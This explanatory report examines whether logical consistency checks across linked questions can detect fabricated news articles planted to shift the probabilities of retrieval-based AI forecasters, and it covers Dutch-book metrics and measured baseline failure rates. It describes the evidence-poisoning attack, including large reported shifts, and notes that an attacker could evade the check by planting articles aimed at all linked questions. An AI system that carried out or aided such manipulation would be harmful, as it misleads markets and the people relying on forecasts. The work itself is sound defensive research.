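# Logical consistency checks as a detector of manipulated AI forecasts

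## What are linked questions, and what is planted evidence?

Logical consistency checks compare a forecaster's answers to related questions to find answers that cannot all be right. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, at least one of those forecasts is wrong, and anyone can tell before tomorrow comes. Researchers have used such checks to grade forecasting systems built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. The checks may also help detect manipulation. Many of these systems search the news before they answer, so someone who wants a particular answer can publish false news for them to find.

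### From a question to a probability

Statistical forecasting extrapolates from tables of past data, while judgmental forecasting weighs news, background knowledge and precedent, and suits questions with few comparable cases. Language models are mostly useful for judgmental forecasting. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds no established advantage for them over specialised models in extrapolating numbers, but describes how they can retrieve evidence and revise a forecast over several steps. A retrieval-based forecaster is a language-model system that searches for documents, reads them and states a probability for a future event.

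In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a forecasting system whose design later work tends to follow. Its input is a yes-or-no question with some background, a deadline and resolution criteria, the rules for deciding what counts as a yes. One sample question is whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. To count as a yes, the rocket had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April.

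The language model first turns the question into search queries. It also breaks the question into smaller ones, so that an election question leads to searches on campaign finance and economic indicators as well as polls. A cheaper model then reads the title and first 250 words of each article returned by news search services, rates its relevance, and discards those with low ratings. The remaining articles are summarised, and the forecasting model receives the fifteen most relevant summaries. It writes arguments for and against, weighs them, considers base rates (how often such things have happened before) and states a probability. The system produces six such forecasts, using different instructions and two versions of the model, and combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that discounts the extremes.

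Much of the system's accuracy comes from the news it retrieves. Halawi and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Their full system scored 0.179 on 914 test questions, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. When they ran it using GPT-4 without special training, it scored 0.186 with news search and 0.206 without, about the same as GPT-4 on its own.

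In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a newer system in which several agents research the same question independently. Each agent is a language model that chooses its own searches, basing each query on the results of the last. A supervisor agent reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to resolve them. A final statistical correction moves the answer away from 50%, because language models' forecasts are too close to it. The system matched expert human forecasters on ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Alur and colleagues also found that single runs were unstable. An agent may miss a key fact, rely on the wrong base rate or produce an outlier, so two answers to the same question can differ even when nobody has interfered.

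Neither design can reliably distinguish true articles from false ones. The relevance filter removes off-topic articles, so it would not catch a fabricated article about the right subject. The supervisor sometimes checks a claim, but it does so by running more news searches.

### The attacker

A planted article is a fabricated or altered article that someone publishes so that a forecaster will retrieve it. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) and *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) study nearly the same attacker, the one this report has in mind throughout. The attacker knows the question and wants to move the probability in a chosen direction. They can publish articles, but they cannot see or change the model, its instructions, the search tool or the queries, and they get no feedback from the system.

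A planted article influences the model only as evidence, the way a false report would influence a human reader. It contains no commands to the model, so this attack differs from prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions placed in the text of a web page.

Planted articles are easy to publish. Zhang and Stadie point out that the indexes behind commercial news search include paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation sites alongside the major publishers. The attacker also doesn't need to turn a no into a yes. Lu and Zhang note that a shift of 0.2 is already valuable to someone manipulating a market. Some of their shifts were far larger. In one case, five fabricated articles moved a forecaster from 0.15 to 0.95 on whether Tether, the company behind a widely used digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025.

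The motive for planting evidence is easiest to see in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and read the price as a probability. Protos' *Traders earned 10x on fake news that Strategy sold bitcoin* describes how a false rumour about Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, raised the odds of a sale on the Polymarket exchange from as low as 3% to as high as 45%. The odds fell back to 4% once the company's Michael Saylor denied it. The rumour came from a misleading reading of a screenshot and affected traders, not language models, so the case shows little beyond how much false news can be worth.

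A case from August 2026 comes closer to planted evidence. A 21-year-old man invented a polling firm and released made-up polls on the Los Angeles mayor's race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Several news organisations reported the figures as genuine, according to KERA News' *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026). He called it a social experiment, and the exchange Kalshi, where he had an account, found no bets by him on those races. A retrieval-based forecaster searching for polls at the time could have found the false numbers in real news reports.

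### Questions that constrain one another

Linked questions are questions whose answers logically constrain one another. Suppose a city's tram drivers are in dispute with their employer, and the starting question is whether they will strike before Christmas.

The negation of "Will the drivers strike before Christmas?" is "Will the drivers not strike before Christmas?" Exactly one of the two must happen, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. A wider question is whether any public-transport workers in the city will strike before Christmas. A drivers' strike would count, so the wider event must be at least as likely as a drivers' strike. A conjunction adds a second event, such as whether the drivers will strike and the head of the tram company will resign, both before Christmas. That cannot be more likely than the strike alone. A conditional question is whether the head of the company will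 resign before Christmas if the drivers strike before then. The probability of a strike, multiplied by this conditional probability, must equal the probability of both.

A contradiction is a set of answers that breaks one of these requirements. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds tests on ten such relations. It gives the example of a forecaster that assigns a probability of 0.5 to Donald Trump being elected president and 0.7 to someone else being elected. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example, in which a forecaster assigns 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. The second probability can't consistently be higher than the first, because a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least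 1%.

In both examples at least one number must be wrong, but we can't tell which from logic alone. In the election example, the first answer may be too low or the second too high. Yuan and colleagues show that averaging the two can make a correct forecast wrong.

The links also have to be exact. "Will Starship's launch slip into May?" is not quite the negation of the question about a liftoff before 1 May, because if the rocket exploded on the pad in April, the answer to both would be no. A forecaster could so give the two questions probabilities that add up to less than 100% without making an error. Paleka and colleagues had a language model check every set of questions for this kind of slip and reject those that failed.

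A capable model can miss something so elementary mostly because it never gets the questions together. Yuan and colleagues explain that users of these systems ask each question separately, and each one starts its own search and reasoning. In their election example, the reasoning for one question might focus on nomination procedures and party management, and the reasoning for the other on the economy and the polls.

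### The proposal, and two doubts

Answering linked questions separately can produce contradictions, but it is also why a consistency check might reveal planted evidence. An attacker writes an article to change the answer to one question. The forecaster runs different searches for the linked questions, and these may miss the planted article or rank it below genuine news. If so, the answer to the target question changes while the others stay the same, and the answers become inconsistent. The third column below shows this with invented numbers for a false report that the tram drivers have voted to strike.

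| Question | No planted article | Article affects only the first answer | Article affects the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers strike before Christmas | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Drivers do not strike before Christmas | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Any public-transport workers strike | 30% | 30% | 75% |
| Drivers strike and company head resigns | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Company head resigns if drivers strike | 20% | 20% | 20% |

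When the article affects only the first answer, the forecast probabilities of a strike and of no strike add up to 150%. The probability of a drivers' strike is higher than that of a strike by anyone. The probability of the conjunction is 4%, although the other answers require 14%.

A supporter of the proposal would stress that a contradiction is visible as soon as the system has answered. Nobody knows whether a forecast was right until the question resolves, which took 42 days on average in the data of Halawi and colleagues and can take years. Even then, outcomes may not help much. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, average accuracy barely changed under attack, because the attacker's chosen direction sometimes turned out to be right. Asking the model whether an article is fake works no better, since the models they tested flagged nearly all the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine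 ones. A consistency check only requires asking the same system a few more questions, without outcomes, a list of trusted publishers or control over the search index.

No published study appears to have planted an article to mislead an AI forecaster and then checked the forecaster's answers to linked questions for contradictions. The case for the detector has so far been inferred from related results, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

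Forecasters contradict themselves even when nobody has manipulated them. Paleka and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini, with no attacker and no news search, failed the negation check on 58% of the question pairs they drew from forecasting platforms. Even real news can make forecasts less consistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked for probabilities about stock returns and got less coherent answers when they added the company's name and a genuine headline. Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) does report excellent scores for most models on two simple consistency measures. But if a system fails a check on half of its unmanipulated forecasts, one more failure gives little reason to suspect an attacker.

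The other doubt concerns the last column of the table, where the false report has affected the whole set of answers. They still fit together perfectly: 70% and 30% add up to 100%, the wider event is more likely than the narrower one, and 70% of 20% is 14%. The conditional answer did not need to change, because a strike vote is weak evidence of what the company's head would do once a strike began. Coherent answers can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar observe that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome, such as every stock rising by exactly 150%, is perfectly coherent.

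This could happen without extra effort by the attacker. A forecaster that searches widely may find the same false report when working on any of the five questions. The multi-agent systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt retrieved the planted article in about nine out of ten runs on the questions it targeted. An attacker who expected a consistency check could also plant more articles aimed at the linked questions.

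## What does probability theory require of linked answers, and how is a violation measured?

A trader who is offered contradictory prices can make money without knowing anything about the events. Mathematicians use this fact to define a contradiction among forecasts and to measure its size. They treat each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A forecaster that gives a tram drivers' strike a 20% chance is then offering to buy or sell a strike ticket for 20 cents. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that makes the trader a profit whatever happens.

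### De Finetti's theorem

The central result goes back to Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). In the form that Andrews and Sarkar use, a finite set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Skyrms explains in *Coherence* that de Finetti took a person's probability for an event to be the value they put on a contract that pays a fixed prize if the event happens. If no bettor can make a Dutch book against those values, the values must obey the laws of probability.

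Two bets are enough to prove the result for an event and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone who assigns 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its denial. They would pay $1.02 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $1, so they are certain to lose 2 cents. If the tram forecaster gives 70% to a strike and 80% to no strike, a trader sells it both tickets for $1.50, pays out $1 and keeps 50 cents. If the two probabilities add up to less than 100%, the trader instead buys both tickets for less than $1 and collects $1.

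When the probabilities add up to exactly 100%, no combination of tickets guarantees a profit. If the strike ticket costs p, the no-strike ticket costs 1 − p. Buying a strike ticket gains 1 − p if the drivers strike and loses p if they don't. Buying a no-strike ticket loses 1 − p if they strike and gains p if they don't, which is the same as selling a strike ticket. Any mixture of the two therefore amounts to buying or selling some number of strike tickets, which can't make a profit in both outcomes.

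The same two-part argument works for larger sets of events. If one distribution produces all the prices, then every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets, so no combination can make money in every outcome. For the converse, each possible outcome can be written as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each event that happens. The coherent sets of answers are exactly the weighted averages of these lists, and these averages form a solid shape with flat sides. If the forecaster's answers lie outside the shape, a flat boundary separates them from it, and the coefficients in the boundary's equation give the stakes for a Dutch book.

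The theorem applies to a language model's answers only if the bets are all available at the same time, because news that breaks between two answers may give the forecaster good reason to set inconsistent prices. The model also doesn't bet. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of its responses, which may or may not reflect anything it believes, and a detector can work from the responses alone.

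### Ten rules for linked questions

Paleka and colleagues turn the laws of probability into ten checks. In the table below, F(P) is the forecaster's answer to question P. In the examples, P is whether drivers will strike and Q is whether the head of the tram company will resign, both before Christmas. The invented probabilities are 20% for P, 10% for Q and 4% for both. That leaves 16% for a strike without a resignation, 6% for a resignation without a strike and 74% for neither. The last four probabilities form a single distribution, and every example that involves only P and Q follows from it.

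| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | Strike 20%, no strike 80% |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P in other words) | "Will the drivers strike before Christmas?" 20%; "Will the drivers walk out before 25 December?" 20% |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 20% + 10% = 26% + 4% |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 26% = 20% + 6% |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q if P) = F(P and Q) | A resignation has a 20% chance if there is a strike: 20% × 20% = 4% |
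| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q if P) × F(R if P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | R is the city taking over the company, with a 50% chance if both others happen: 20% × 20% × 50% = 2% |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P if Q) × F(Q) + F(P if not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | A strike has a 40% chance with a resignation and about 17.8% without: 40% × 10% + 17.8% × 90% = 20% |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(S), where P implies S | Drivers strike 20%, any public-transport workers strike 30% |
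| And | F(P and Q) is at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) | The probability of both must lie between 0% and 10% |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) and at most 1 | The probability of at least one must lie between 20% and 30% |

The "consequence", "and" and "or" rules are inequalities, while the other seven are equalities. If a coherent forecaster changes only its answer to P, every equality in the table that contains F(P) breaks, except in degenerate cases such as a conditional probability of zero. An inequality can still hold after such a change. The strike probability can rise from 20% to 30% before it exceeds the probability of a strike by any public-transport workers, and it can fall to zero without breaking that rule. To limit a fall, we need a narrower event, such as a drivers' strike that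 lasts more than a week, which can't be more likely than a drivers' strike of any length.

The and check can leave a lot of slack. When the planted article raises the strike probability from 20% to 70% and nothing else changes, the forecasts still pass, because the probability of both events is 4% and the permitted range is still 0% to 10%. They fail the conditional check, which requires the probability of both events to be 14%. That check needs one more question, about the chance of a resignation if there is a strike, but it permits only a single value instead of a range.

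A useless forecaster can pass even some of the equality checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes the paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence checks. It also passes the and-or check, since both sides equal 100%. It fails the conditional check, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%, and the but check, because 50% plus 50% is 100%, not 50%. A detector therefore needs several kinds of check.

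Checks that involve a second event also need one that is relevant to the first. Paleka and colleagues wanted to avoid questions such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. A language model rated 2,000 possible pairings for relevance, and they kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. They also had a model write each combined question in ordinary prose, with its own resolution criteria, because an artificial format might change how a forecaster answers.

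As a further check, Paleka and colleagues suggest asking which of two events is more likely and comparing the answer with the probability stated for each. Another suggestion is to ask about a quantity at successive dates or thresholds and check that the forecasts come in the right order.

### The arbitrage metric

The size of a Dutch book can measure a violation only if something limits the trader's profit. If the forecaster accepts any number of bets at fixed prices, every contradiction is worth an unlimited amount, because a trader who makes 1 cent on one pair of tickets can keep buying pairs. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the forecaster's answers as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automatic dealer whose prices move as people trade.

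A trader in such a market profits by moving a price towards the truth. If they move the price of an event from p₀ to p, they earn log p − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't, where the logarithms are natural and the market is scaled to $1. For example, a trader who raises a price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns about 18 cents if the event happens and loses about 22 cents if it doesn't.

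Suppose the forecaster gives probability a to a strike and b to no strike. The trader moves the prices to a consistent pair, p and 1 − p, and the combined profit is:

- 2 log p − log a − log(1 − b) if the drivers strike
- 2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log b if they don't

A higher p raises the profit in the event of a strike and lowers it otherwise. The trader wants the smaller of the two to be as large as possible, which happens when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

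(p / (1 − p))² = a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b).

Solving for p and putting it back into either line gives the guaranteed profit, which is the arbitrage metric V:

V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

If the answers are consistent, b equals 1 − a, and the two square roots are a and 1 − a. These add up to 1, so V = −2 log 1 = 0. For any other pair of answers, the square roots add up to less than 1, so V is positive.

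With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the square roots are √0.2 ≈ 0.4472 and √0.3 ≈ 0.5477. They add up to 0.9949, so V is about 0.0102. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match this case, in which the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add up to 110%. With answers of 0.5 and 0.51, V is only about 0.0001. The excess over 100% is a tenth as large, but V is about a hundredth as large, so the metric gives small disagreements very low scores.

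The same gap gives a higher V when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 100% by ten points, as do 0.5 and 0.6, but V is about 0.057, more than five times as high. The first answer implies that the negation has an 11% chance, and the second gives it 1%. Someone setting odds would regard those as much further apart than 50% and 60%. For small gaps, V is approximately d² / (4m(1 − m)), where d is the gap and m is the midpoint between a and 1 − b. V is higher near the ends because m(1 − m) shrinks towards zero as m approaches 0 or 1.

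This affects which manipulations the check would detect. If a forecaster's clean answers are 20% for a strike and 80% for no strike, a planted article that affects only the strike question can raise that answer to 28% without failing the check, while 29% fails. Raising it to 40% gives a score of about 0.049, nearly five times the pass mark. If the clean answers are 2% and 98%, a rise to 5% passes and 6% fails.

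The same method works for the other rules. It adds up the trader's profit on all the questions for each combination of answers that logic allows, then chooses the prices that maximize the lowest total. If a question is conditional on a strike and there is no strike, the bet on that question is cancelled and its profit is zero. Paleka and colleagues solve the paraphrase, negation and conditional checks exactly. For the rest, they use a numerical method that gradually adjusts the prices until they are consistent, keeping the profit equal in all outcomes.

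For a conditional check with answers x for P, y for Q if P, and z for both, the exact solution is

V = −2 log( √(xyz) + √((1 − xy)(1 − z)) ).

This compares the product xy with the direct answer z in the same way that the paraphrase formula compares two answers to one question. In the tram example, raising the strike probability from 20% to 70% raises the product from 4% to 14%, and V is about 0.033. The negation check gives 0.29 for the same false answer. If the strike probability rises only to 40%, the product rises to 8%, and the conditional check passes with a score of about 0.007. When the linked event is unlikely to follow from the target event, multiplying by the low conditional probability shrinks the shift, so the conditional check can miss a manipulation that the negation check would catch.

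### A test based on sampling error

Paleka and colleagues also propose a frequentist metric, named after the school of statistics that treats probabilities as frequencies. A hypothetical forecaster with a perfect simulation of the world runs it n times for each question and reports the share of runs in which the event happened. Even this forecaster would sometimes give probabilities for a strike and no strike that add up to 102%, because it runs new simulations for each question and the results vary by chance.

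The statistical error in each answer has a variance of about F(P)(1 − F(P)) / n. For a negation pair, the errors on both questions contribute to the gap between the total and 100%. The score is the size of that gap divided by

√( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 ).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecaster is certain. Paleka and colleagues set n at 400 and allow 2.58 standard deviations, which would include 99% of the ideal forecaster's results. Dividing 2.58 by the square root of 400 gives a maximum passing score of 0.129. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128, so they just pass.

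They derive a similar test for each of the ten rules by working out how errors in the individual answers would affect the two sides of the rule. When a rule is an inequality, answers that satisfy it score zero. If the answers violate it, the test treats the breached limit as an equality and measures how far the answers are from it.

For small violations, the arbitrage metric V is roughly half the square of the frequentist score, so the two are nearly the same measure on different scales. The frequentist threshold is slightly stricter. For example, answers of 50% and 59.5% fail the frequentist test but pass the arbitrage test.

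The 99% figure describes an imaginary forecaster with 400 simulations, and Paleka and colleagues say they have not estimated the variance of any real system. A real forecaster may fail the test far more than 1% of the time even when nobody has attacked it, as o1-mini did. The test also assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which may not hold for a retrieval-based forecaster that reads some of the same articles for each question.

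### Profit per unit staked

The arbitrage and frequentist metrics measure violations of one rule at a time. Andrews and Sarkar measure the inconsistency of an entire set of answers at once. They keep the prices fixed, as in the original Dutch book, and limit the trader's stakes instead. The trader may buy or sell tickets, or fractions of tickets, on any of the events, but the total number bought and sold can't exceed one. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

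Calculating the highest profit a trader can guarantee starts with a list of outcomes, meaning every possible combination of the events happening or not happening. Two unrelated events have four outcomes. For each outcome, the trader's profit is the sum of stake × (1 − price) over the events that happen, minus the sum of stake × price over those that don't, with negative stakes for sales. A linear program then finds the stakes that maximise the worst profit across the outcomes. Linear programming is a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints that are straight-line equations or inequalities.

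Their worked example concerns a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two ranges together make up the third, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833.

The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The purchases cost about $0.2611 and the sale brings in about $0.2722, so the trader makes about $0.0111 whatever the return turns out to be. If the return falls in one of the narrow ranges, the trader collects a third of a dollar on that range and owes the same amount on the wide one. If it falls outside both, nobody pays anything.

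The guaranteed profit of 0.0111 also measures how far the answers are from being consistent. Raising the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the highest by 0.0111 makes them consistent, at about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806. If every change were smaller than 0.0111, the answers would still be inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit always equals the smallest maximum change to any answer that makes the whole set coherent. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short version of the proof and credits the result to earlier work on measures of incoherence.

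Checking the whole set of answers can reveal contradictions that smaller checks miss. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three candidates for one job a 50% chance. Any two of these answers are compatible, because the third candidate could have no chance, but all three add up to 150%. A trader who sells a third of a ticket on each candidate collects 50 cents in total and pays out at most 33 cents. Dragonevskiy shows that checks on small groups of answers give a lower bound on the full measure, and that the full calculation belongs to a class of problems with no known method that stays fast as they grow. This difficulty hardly matters for a detector with five or ten linked questions, because even ten events with no logical connection between them have only 1,024 possible outcomes, which a computer can handle easily.

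Andrews and Sarkar define the measure only for events and their combinations, so it does not cover conditional questions. A detector that used it to test conditional answers would have to add bets that become void if the condition fails, as Paleka and colleagues do.

### Choosing a measure for detection

The table below applies the three formulas to six pairs of answers about a strike and its negation. The last two rows start from a clean forecast of 20% and 80% and show the pair after a planted article has changed only the strike answer.

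| Strike, no strike | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric | Profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 51% | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 50%, 60% | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| 6%, 98% | 0.011 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| 89%, 1% | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.050 |
| 40%, 80% | 0.049 | 0.316 | 0.100 |
| 70%, 80% | 0.292 | 0.821 | 0.250 |
| Pass mark | 0.01 | 0.129 | None |

For a negation pair, profit per unit staked is half the gap, regardless of the probabilities. It therefore rates 50% and 60% as a much worse violation than 6% and 98%, while the arbitrage and frequentist metrics rate the two pairs as about equally bad. Those two metrics are more likely to detect an attacker who triples the forecast for an unlikely event from 2% to 6%. Profit per unit staked is easier to interpret if the concern is any shift above a certain number of percentage points.

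Andrews and Sarkar set no passing score, but they note that rounding to four decimal places could produce a score of at most 0.00005, so anything above that is a real inconsistency. A detector would need a higher threshold, based on the same forecaster's unmanipulated answers. Averaging several answers to each question before calculating the profit can help, because the resulting profit is never higher than the average of the separate profits and can be lower.

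The measures also combine evidence differently. Paleka and colleagues express every arbitrage score as a profit in the same market, so they can add scores from different rules. But the sum can count one error several times. When the tram forecaster says 70% for a strike and its other answers stay the same, the negation check contributes 0.29, the consequence check 0.17 and the conditional check 0.03. The total is about 0.50, but all three failures come from one answer, so a detector shouldn't treat them as independent warnings.

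Profit per unit staked avoids the double counting but can hide further contradictions. For the four tram questions that aren't conditional, it gives 0.25, the same score as for the negation pair alone. When Andrews and Sarkar pooled questions about two stocks with no questions linking them, the pool's score was the higher of the two separate scores, not their sum. Adding events never lowers the score, so a long list of questions will tend to look worse than a short one. A detector would have to compare clean and attacked forecasts on the same set of questions.

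None of the three scores can show which answer in a single pair is wrong, because each is calculated from only those two answers. The trader's corrected price can't show this either. For two paraphrases with answers of 0.7 and 0.4, Paleka and colleagues find that the trader moves both to 0.555, a compromise whether or not one of them was right.

Asking more questions can narrow down which answer is wrong. In the tram example, removing the 70% answer makes the rest consistent. An 80% chance of no strike implies a 20% chance of a strike, which is below 30% and, multiplied by 20%, gives 4%. Removing any other single answer leaves a contradiction, so if only one answer is wrong, it must be the 70%.

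That inference fails if the planted article has affected most of the set. Suppose the article raises the probability given for the strike to 70%, for a strike by any public-transport workers to 75% and for the conjunction to 14%, while the answer for no strike stays at 80% and the conditional answer at 20%. The 80% is then the only answer whose removal makes the others consistent, even though it is correct.

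## How often do forecasters break the rules when nobody is attacking them?

Language models contradict themselves so often that a failed check alone is weak evidence of an attack. Published failure rates for unmanipulated forecasts range from a few per cent to 80%, depending on the model, the check and the threshold for passing.

### Forecasters without news search

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, which they expanded into 1,220 variants. They ran each experiment several times, took the median answer, and called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its negation, a violation is strong if the two probabilities sum to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-3.5 had strong violations on 52.6% of these pairs and GPT-4 on 10.9%. When they asked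 GPT-4 the same question in several wordings, its answers differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases.

GPT-4 did much worse on Bayes' rule, which requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B. It had strong violations on 58.8% of the question sets, not far below GPT-3.5's 68.6%. The rate is high partly because the Bayes score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counts as strong.

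Paleka and colleagues built a larger test from 242 questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. Articles mostly report things that happened, so questions written from them would usually resolve to yes. To offset this, a model swapped the key names in the questions while keeping the theme. GPT-4o then wrote the linked questions, which gave 500 sets for each of the ten checks. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered them, with and without written reasoning. None could search the news, because the news service that Halawi and colleagues' system relied on had since closed its interface.

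The table below shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed each check by the arbitrage metric. The frequentist metric gave higher failure rates on every check, up to 80% on the "but" check for the news questions.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% |
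| And | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% |
| But | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% |

The "consequence" and "and" checks have the lowest violation rates on both sets of questions, probably because they are inequalities, which leave room for error. The pass mark here was about twice as strict for probabilities near 50%, so these rates don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4.

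Many of the failures were also large. o1-mini's average violation on the negation check was 0.07, the same score a forecaster would get for giving 50% to an event and 75% to its negation. In the tram example, a planted article that raises the strike forecast from 20% to 40% without changing the forecast for its negation scores 0.049, so the manipulated forecasts would look more consistent than o1-mini's average answer when nobody is attacking it.

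Newer models can do far better. Andrews and Sarkar gave fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, about all 14 events those ranges can form. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. On a single negation pair, those profits would correspond to gaps of 0.4 and 40 percentage points.

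Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer commercial models, so incoherence doesn't simply fall with each release. Their study can't show whether reasoning or size improves coherence, because they used each provider's default reasoning setting and didn't vary either factor separately. Dragonevskiy compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the typical violation on a mix of simple checks fell almost to zero in the larger one. But the larger version gave answers close to 0 or 1 nearly everywhere, so part of the improvement may be overconfidence.

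How often forecasts contradict each other depends on the questions as well as the model. Andrews and Sarkar compared question sets of equal size and found that GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent on sets with richer logical links. A detector needs these links to constrain the answers, but they also lead to more contradictions in forecasts that nobody has manipulated.

### Forecasters that search the news

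Yuan and colleagues came closest to measuring a retrieval-based forecaster in normal use. They gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote linked questions for each, producing sets averaging about seven questions.

The figures here are average errors, not failure rates. When forecasters gave probabilities for an event and its negation, the average squared gap between the sum and 1 was 0.047. The square root of that average is about 22 percentage points, which indicates the typical gap but gives extra weight to large ones. It was 28 points on questions from prediction markets and 13 on questions from economic, financial and other datasets. Someone who plants articles to move a bet would target the market questions, where the background error is larger.

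We can't work out from an average how many pairs would fail. If a forecaster had a gap of 22 points on every pair, all of them would fail the check that Paleka and colleagues use. Another forecaster could have the same average with a gap of 80 points on 7% of pairs and no gap on the rest. The negation check would be useless for the first forecaster but still fairly informative for the second.

Errors were even bigger for larger sets of alternatives. When a set of events covered every possibility without overlap, the forecast probabilities should have summed to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 47 points. Forecasts were more consistent for nested events, such as winning by at least 1% and winning by at least 5%. The probability given to the narrower event exceeded that given to the broader one by an average of 1.9 points per step, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. A low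 score is easier to achieve on this check because the narrower event's probability only has to be no higher than the broader one's.

### Where honest contradictions come from

A forecaster may give different answers to the same question because its output is partly random. Yuan and colleagues ran their forecaster ten times on each question and averaged the answers. This reduced the squared error by 76% on negation pairs but by only 21% on larger sets of alternatives. If the runs were independent, these figures imply that randomness caused about 85% of the original error on negation pairs but only about a quarter of the error on the larger sets. The rest must come from biases that repeat in every run. For example, if a forecaster always gives each option slightly too high a probability, the total will exceed 100% by more as the number of options grows.

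Randomness mattered much less in the tests without search. Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times in identical words and found that random variation explained less than 20% of the strong violations. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time in the stock experiment, so averaging helped little. Search could explain the difference, since each run can read different pages. But nobody has isolated that effect, and the studies used different models and questions. Lu and Zhang also had to allow for an average change of 6 points between two clean runs of their forecaster.

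Retrieved documents can make a forecaster's answers to linked questions inconsistent, even without an attack. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a forecasting model called EF-8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when it didn't. Some of that difference may arise because well-covered events are easier to forecast. Still, if a search for one linked question finds a decisive report and a search for another misses it, the answers are likely to disagree. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) finds that adding recent news sometimes makes forecasts worse, and lists anchoring on rumours as one cause. A true but misleading rumour could therefore cause the same kind of contradiction as a planted article.

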